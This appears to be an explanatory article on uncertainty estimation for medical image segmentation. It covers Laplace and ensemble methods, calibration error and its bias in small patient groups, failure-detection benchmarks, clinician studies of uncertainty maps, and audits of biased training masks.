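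They applied all three measures to 1,980 lung images, and each measure put a different model first. The GED ranking seemed to follow detection. The probabilistic U-Net may therefore have come first in the 2021 study, where half of the annotations were blank, because it was better at leaving masks blank at the right rate, and not because it drew better edges. Zepf and colleagues suggest that users may accept worse outlines of lung lesions in return for better detection, but users need separate scores for outlines and detection to make that choice.

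### Checking whether an image is familiar

All of these methods learn about disagreement from the training images. The predicted disagreement may be meaningless for an image from an unfamiliar scanner, or of something the model has never seen. Zepf and colleagues therefore recommend a check they call epistemic gatekeeping. The model first uses its epistemic uncertainty to test whether an image resembles the training data. If it does, the user can interpret the aleatoric estimate. If it doesn't, the software warns that the segmentation may be unreliable.

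Feragen's group had already worked on a model that combines both parts. Zepf, Wanna and colleagues (2023), in *Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, start with a trained stochastic segmentation network, which supplies the aleatoric part. For the epistemic part, they place a Gaussian distribution over the network's weights, centred on the trained values:

$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}(\theta \mid \theta_{\text{MAP}}, H^{-1})$$

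Here $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ is the trained set of weights and $H$, the Hessian matrix, describes how sharply the loss curves around it. If a small change to a weight raises the loss steeply, the data constrain that weight tightly and the Gaussian is narrow. If the loss is nearly flat, many values fit about equally well and the Gaussian is wide. Sampling from it gives slightly different networks, which should disagree more on unfamiliar images.

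In earlier approximations, the computation needed to estimate the curvature grew with the square of the number of pixels, which made it impractical even for images of 64 by 64. Zepf, Wanna and colleagues worked backwards through the network and kept only the diagonal of the matrix at each layer, so the computation grows linearly with the number of pixels. Doubling an image's width and height then takes about four times as much computation, instead of sixteen. They also extended the method to the direct connections between the two halves of the U-Net.

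They compared this Laplace approximation with ensembles and dropout, combining each with three ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty. For the skin images, the unfamiliar test sets were crops of healthy skin, pictures of healthy skin from social networks and smartphone photographs of lesions. To make unfamiliar MRI scans, they added artefacts such as ghosting and noise to scans of the prostate and of brain tumours (the BraTS dataset). They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one.

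The Laplace versions had the highest scores on the prostate and skin images but scored below dropout on the brain scans. They did best with measures that compare the sampled networks' predictions directly, such as the variance of the lesion probability at each pixel, and worse with mutual information, the standard epistemic measure. They also scored images with motion artefacts as unfamiliar, even though the training images had included such artefacts.

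Aleatoric measures separated familiar from unfamiliar images about as well as epistemic ones. Zepf, Wanna and colleagues take this as a sign that the two remain strongly correlated. This complicates the gatekeeping idea, since a gate built on such a measure could reject an ordinary scan merely because its lesion has a blurred edge.

### Keeping the two uncertainties apart

Other groups had the same problem. In *ValUES*, Kahl and colleagues could separate the two kinds of uncertainty on artificial images of spheres and cubes, where they controlled both the blur and the unfamiliar shapes. On lung nodules, epistemic measures often matched the radiologists' disagreement about as well as aleatoric ones did, though in theory they shouldn't. Epistemic measures were still better at recognising unfamiliar images, but how much better depended on how ambiguous the data were.

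Kahl and colleagues tested aleatoric and epistemic methods one at a time. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues, a group of other DTU researchers and one in Lucerne, tested them in combination. They paired four aleatoric models with five epistemic options, including no epistemic part, and dropped the one pairing with no uncertainty to decompose, leaving the 19 combinations mentioned earlier. The tasks were calibration, recognising unfamiliar images and matching annotator disagreement.

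To gauge how entangled the two uncertainties were, they compared the measure that theory recommends for a task with the one it doesn't:

$$\Delta = s\,\frac{\arctan(U_c/U_i) - \pi/4}{\pi/4}$$

$U_c$ is the score of the recommended measure and $U_i$ is the score of the alternative. The sign $s$ is 1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower scores are better. If epistemic uncertainty scores 0.8 at recognising unfamiliar images and aleatoric uncertainty scores 0.6, $\Delta$ is about 0.18. If the scores are equal, $\Delta$ is 0. $\Delta$ is an indirect measure because it compares usefulness rather than statistical dependence, and Christensen and colleagues warn against reading much into its absolute value.

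Ensembles generally had the best values of $\Delta$ as well as the best performance. The table gives the average performance rank of some of the combinations over the three tasks, where 1 is best and 19 worst:

| Combination | Lung CT | MRI of throat tumours | Retina photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of plain U-Nets | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Ensemble of stochastic segmentation networks | 7.9 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
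| Ensemble of probabilistic U-Nets | 8.4 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| Plain U-Net with dropout | 10.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Probabilistic U-Net alone | 15.2 | 18.3 | 15.7 |

The ensemble of plain networks was strong on every task. On the lung scans, only an ensemble of diffusion models ranked above it, at 3.7. Christensen and colleagues think ensembles do well because their members start training from different points and end up more diverse than dropout's variants, which all come from a single training run. They suggest dropout for users who can't train five networks.

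The probabilistic U-Net's poor ranks may not contradict the 2021 study, because the tests differ. Czolbe and colleagues compared whole masks, while Christensen and colleagues checked whether the uncertainty map had high values at the pixels where annotators differed. A model can do well on the second test without producing a single plausible alternative mask. A clinician who wants several complete outlines to choose from still has a reason to use a model built to produce them.

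Even in this study, the separation was incomplete. How well a combination recognised unfamiliar images should have depended only on the epistemic method, but except with ensembles, it also depended on the aleatoric model, especially for the lung scans. One likely cause is that the epistemic part was small, though multiplying it by a constant before adding it to the aleatoric part didn't help.

Christensen and colleagues left out the Laplace approximation, so their results don't show whether it would have beaten an ensemble on the same images. Most of their unfamiliar images were artificial, made by adding blur, noise or other distortions to the lung and throat scans. Only the retina photographs involved a real change of equipment. They trained the models on images from one make of camera and tested them on images from two others.

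## Calibration, clinicians and deployment

The 2021 study by Czolbe and colleagues found that entropy tends to be higher where a mask is wrong. It didn't test whether a model that is 95% confident about a set of pixels is wrong about one in twenty of them or one in five, which a clinic also needs to know.

### Stated confidence and actual errors

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort pixels into bins by the model's confidence, which is the probability of the class it chose. They then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its pixels that the model labelled correctly:

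$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of pixels in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of pixels, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share labelled correctly and $\text{conf}_b$ is the average confidence. Consider an invented model with two bins:

| Bin | Pixels | Average confidence | Labelled correctly | Errors implied | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
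| Confident | 800 | 0.95 | 80% | 40 | 160 |
| Unsure | 200 | 0.65 | 55% | 70 | 90 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14. The model ranks its errors correctly, since 45% of the unsure pixels are wrong, compared with 20% of the confident ones. It would therefore do well on a test like the one in the 2021 study. But it makes 250 errors where its probabilities imply 110. The gap between the actual and implied error rates is widest in the confident bin, which a hurried user is most likely to skip.

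Petersen, Ganz, Feragen and colleagues explain in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) that calibration and ranking are independent. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If a model instead gives 0.49 to everyone without a disease and 0.51 to everyone with it, it ranks patients perfectly, but its probabilities are badly wrong.

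Uncertainty estimates only need to rank regions well to show where to look first. They also need to be calibrated once someone sets a threshold, such as reviewing every region with more than a 5% chance of error. Calibration is often easier to fix than ranking, because developers can use held-out images to rescale the probabilities without changing their order. The fix works only as long as new images resemble the held-out ones.

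A low ECE can also mislead in segmentation, because most pixels are easy background. If 95% of pixels are perfectly calibrated background and the probabilities for the other 5%, the lesion, are off by 0.3, the ECE for the whole image is only 0.015.

### Patient groups of different sizes

A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for one group of patients. Petersen and colleagues call a risk model fair if it is about equally informative for every group, which requires similar calibration across groups and a similar ability to separate people who have the outcome from people who don't. Their paper is about risk scores, which give one number per person, and not about segmentation. But they also warn that standard calibration errors come out higher in smaller groups, even when the model is equally well calibrated for every group, and this applies to the ECE in any field.

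Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, explain why. In a limited sample, the observed frequency falls somewhat above or below the true one. These deviations would cancel out in an ordinary average, but calibration measures take absolute values, which makes them all positive. If the model is perfectly calibrated and the estimate has a standard error of $\sigma$, the expected apparent error is

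$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

Suppose a model correctly predicts a risk of 80% for everyone in two groups. In a group of 25 patients, $\sigma$ is 0.08 and the apparent error averages about 0.06. In a group of 2,500, the apparent error averages about 0.006, so the model would seem ten times worse for the smaller group.

In segmentation, pixels from one scan share a scanner, an anatomy and often an annotator, so their errors tend to be correlated. Twenty patients with a million pixels each are therefore closer to a sample of 20 than to one of 20 million. Counting pixels instead of patients makes every group look larger than it is.

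Petersen and colleagues propose a less biased measure. It subtracts an estimate of the sampling noise and uses as many bins as possible, provided that each bin has at least ten people and the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. In simulations it was more reliable than the standard measures. Sadatsafavi and colleagues use smooth calibration curves instead of bins. Their most effective correction shrinks the observed error curve until the shrunken errors plus sampling noise would produce the observed average error.

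Neither correction makes up for missing data. In one case study, Petersen and colleagues predicted reoffending among young people in Catalonia from 4,652 records. They left out groups with fewer than 100 people in the test set, but the estimates for small groups were still too uncertain to show whether the model was fair. In the other, they predicted depression from registry data on more than 400,000 people and compared groups of at least 2,000. Overall calibration error was below 0.01, but some groups, which tended to be small, were clearly worse calibrated than others. Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval for each group, and they consider it at least as important to represent groups broadly in the test set as in the training set.

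Segmentation studies rarely come close to those numbers. The 2021 study had 144 lung patients in its test set. Splitting them by sex and three age bands would leave an average of 24 per group.

### From a pixel map to a decision about a case

Even a calibrated pixel map doesn't show whether a whole mask is good enough to use. To judge that, software has to reduce the map to a score for each structure or image, and the size of the structure can make the score look better than it is.

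Geißler, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Structure Size as Confounder in Uncertainty Based Segmentation Quality Prediction*, examined 28 structures, from adrenal glands to lungs, on whole-body MRI scans of 30 people. Researchers often judge an uncertainty score by its correlation with the Dice score, but Dice depends heavily on size. If a mask of 10 by 10 pixels is one pixel out of place, its Dice score is 0.90. For a mask of 100 by 100 pixels with the same displacement, it is 0.99. Uncertainty scores based on the overlap between sampled masks have the same property, so small structures get both low Dice and high uncertainty. (The summed entropy in the 2021 study had the opposite bias and rose with size.)

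Across all structures, the correlation between uncertainty and Dice error ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the method. When Geißler and colleagues controlled for structure size, it fell to between 0.54 and 0.82. Uncertainty was still informative, but part of the original correlation arose because small structures are harder to segment. The effect was weaker within a single type of structure.

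Size is a legitimate clue if the only goal is to find bad masks, but then an uncertainty score should have to outperform it. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of segmentation across CT and MRI, includes a baseline that ranks smaller predicted structures as more likely to fail. It also separately counts the structures that the model missed entirely. A score calculated inside the predicted region can't detect these failures, because there is no predicted region. They include missed lesions, which may be the error clinicians fear most.

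The broadest medical comparison is still *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, which used five collections of 3D scans, most of them with test images from other hospitals, scanners or a different mix of patients. Its main measure is how good the accepted masks are as the user rejects more of the doubtful ones. Suppose four masks have errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, where error is 1 minus Dice. Accepting all four gives an average error of 0.25. If the score ranks the worst mask as most doubtful, rejecting that mask lowers the average to 0.13, but if it ranks the third mask as most doubtful, rejecting that one raises the average to 0.27.

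The best method was to train five networks, calculate the Dice score between every pair of their masks and average the scores. Average pixel entropy was usually among the worst methods. On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, masks accepted with the best method had Dice scores more than 0.1 higher than those accepted with a single network's average entropy, partly because an ensemble also segments better.

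More recently, Guarino and colleagues also found that the plain average performed poorly, ranking last for failure detection across their ten datasets. Their best single score averages only the most uncertain pixels, using as many as the predicted object contains. This keeps a large object from getting a high score merely because of its size.

Confident failures are harder to catch. On some kidney scans in the 2024 benchmark, all the networks in the ensemble marked the same masses outside the kidneys, and even an extra kidney, so comparing their masks did not reveal these errors. Guarino and colleagues also found tissue slide images that the model segmented badly but with high confidence. Their combined scores reduced this problem by flagging images whose uncertainty maps look unlike those of familiar images, instead of relying on high average uncertainty.

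Checking whether an image is unfamiliar cannot replace failure detection. In the 2024 benchmark, a method that compares a network's internal features with those of the training images was best at recognising unfamiliar images on most datasets, but not among the best at detecting failures. A model may segment scans from a new hospital well and still fail on a difficult scan from the hospital where it was trained. The epistemic gatekeeping that Zepf and colleagues recommend would therefore reject some good masks and accept some bad ones.

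Someone also has to choose a cut-off for review. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that scores and rankings don't specify how much of an image a reviewer should see, or what share of the errors would remain unseen. A hospital needs both figures to plan its reviews.

### Do clinicians work better with the maps?

Clinicians say they want uncertainty estimates when researchers ask them. Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 radiotherapy clinicians at four institutions in the Netherlands and Belgium for *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy*. Most were unfamiliar with uncertainty estimates, but after an explanation all of them expected the estimates to help.

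The clinicians then rated ten mock-up displays from 0 to 5. They gave the highest score, 3.87, to an outline coloured green where the model was confident and red where it wasn't. A percentage for the whole structure scored 1.73. Many wanted a yes-or-no flag, because without an agreed threshold each person might interpret a percentage differently. Several groups suggested flagging the whole structure first and showing local detail only if the flag was red. This is simple to use, but it makes calibration more important, since the clinician can't see how close a green region was to turning red.

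In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) observed clinicians at work instead of asking for their opinions about pictures. They trained ten networks for each organ on scans of 434 prostate cancer patients at a hospital in Lund, Sweden, and used the spread of the networks' probabilities as the uncertainty map. Four experienced oncologists corrected the model's outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 other patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again with the uncertainty map laid over the scan in colour.

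Three of the four oncologists were faster with the map. Their median times per patient fell from 4.5, 7 and 6 minutes by 0.7, 1 and 2 minutes respectively, or 14–33%. The fourth estimated 7 minutes for both rounds instead of measuring, so those figures don't show whether the map saved time.

The oncologists also changed 50% fewer points (voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels) in the parts of the prostate scans with the lowest uncertainty. Rogowski and colleagues had expected the map to draw attention to uncertain areas, but it seemed mainly to lead oncologists to leave the areas of low uncertainty alone. There was no clear trend for the rectum. As a group, the oncologists reported slightly less confidence in their final prostate outlines with the map.

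Leaving confident areas alone saves time if those areas are correct. The study compared the edited outlines with the model's outlines and with each other, so it can't show whether the skipped edits were needed. Each pair of networks also shared about 89% of their training patients, so a mistake in the training masks could easily appear in all ten and look certain on the map. Rogowski and colleagues warn of overconfidence where the training masks don't match a hospital's own way of outlining.

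A more basic problem is that the round with the map always came second. An oncologist who has already corrected 35 outlines may be faster the second time even without a map.

Three of the same researchers worked on a study that addressed this, *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation* (Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, 2026), in which six clinicians edited outlines for ten patients in two sessions. According to an abstract published by ESTRO (2026), the European radiotherapy society, the sessions were two months apart, and in each one a clinician edited five outlines with a map and five without, in random order. This spread any benefit from practice over both conditions.

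Each patient already had five outlines by different experts. The researchers picked one at random to stand in for the model's outline and used the variation among the experts as the uncertainty map. They told the clinicians that a model had produced both. Because the maps showed real disagreement among experts, a poor uncertainty estimate can't explain the result.

The median editing time was 4.2 minutes with the map and 4.1 without it, and the amount of editing was also comparable. Practice had a much larger effect. From the first session to the second, the median time fell from 6.2 minutes to 3.4, and the median volume edited fell from 3.0 cubic centimetres to 1.1. In interviews, the clinicians expressed little trust in the maps and mostly used them to confirm decisions they had already made. Workload, mood and memory seemed to influence the clinicians more than the maps did.

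A practice effect of that size could account for all of the time saved in the prostate study, but we can't be sure it did, because the two studies differed in the organs, the number of cases and the gap between sessions. If practice were the only cause, one might also expect fewer edits to the rectum, but Rogowski and colleagues found no clear trend there. Still, the rectal cancer study has the stronger design, so its result is better evidence on whether maps save time.

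It was still small, with 60 edits in each condition and widely varying times, so it could have missed a saving of half a minute. Both studies also used outlines that were already good. In the prostate study, the median Dice score between the outlines before and after correction was 0.97–0.99, which left little for a map to improve. The clinicians in the rectal study thought maps might be more useful for poor outlines, if they came to trust the maps. Neither study tested poor outlines, where a warning would matter most.

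### When the safety tools fail

Uncertainty maps are one of several kinds of tool meant to make medical AI safer. Others explain a model's output, for example by highlighting the parts of a scan that influenced a diagnosis, or correct differences in performance between groups of patients. Feragen thinks these tools also need testing, because many are "essentially AI systems of their own", in the words of a biography for one of Feragen's talks.

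Feragen's project Responsibly Uncertain, or RespUncible, studies how failures of explanation and fairness methods relate to a model's uncertainty. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which lists a grant of about 11 million Danish kroner, says the project will also demonstrate how these methods can fail. If uncertainty predicts the failures, users could tell when to rely on an explanation and when to ignore it. For example, if five retrained copies of a model agree on a diagnosis but highlight different parts of the scan, the diagnosis may be sound even though the explanation is arbitrary.

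According to the project description, the EU's AI Act is expected to spread the use of such tools. The Act's duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The description sets out a goal and reports no results. Petersen and colleagues' paper does give an example of a fairness tool failing, because the standard calibration error can make a model look unfair to a small group when it isn't. A wide confidence interval is a sign that this may be happening. But that interval reflects uncertainty about the measurement, whereas RespUncible proposes to use the model's own uncertainty, which is harder to interpret.

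Biased training masks are a difficult case for that proposal. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2026), a paper in DTU's research database, audits the automated masks supplied with MAMA-MIA, the breast tumour dataset that Lüth and colleagues also used. The masks were worse for younger patients, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as the source of the scans. They suspect a physiological cause that also makes these tumours harder for radiologists. Differences between ethnic groups varied by site and changed when data from several sources were pooled, so an overall average could hide a problem at one hospital.

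If the training masks regularly left out the outer rim of tumours in younger patients, a model trained on them would confidently repeat the error. It would also look well calibrated, even when tested separately on younger patients, if the test masks had the same fault.

Uncertainty could reveal other faults in the training data. If some masks for younger patients included the rim and others left it out, a well-trained model would be unsure about those pixels. If there were too few younger patients, the members of an ensemble might disagree about them. A consistent error produces neither signal, so someone has to find it by comparing the masks with independent expert outlines, separately for each group of patients.
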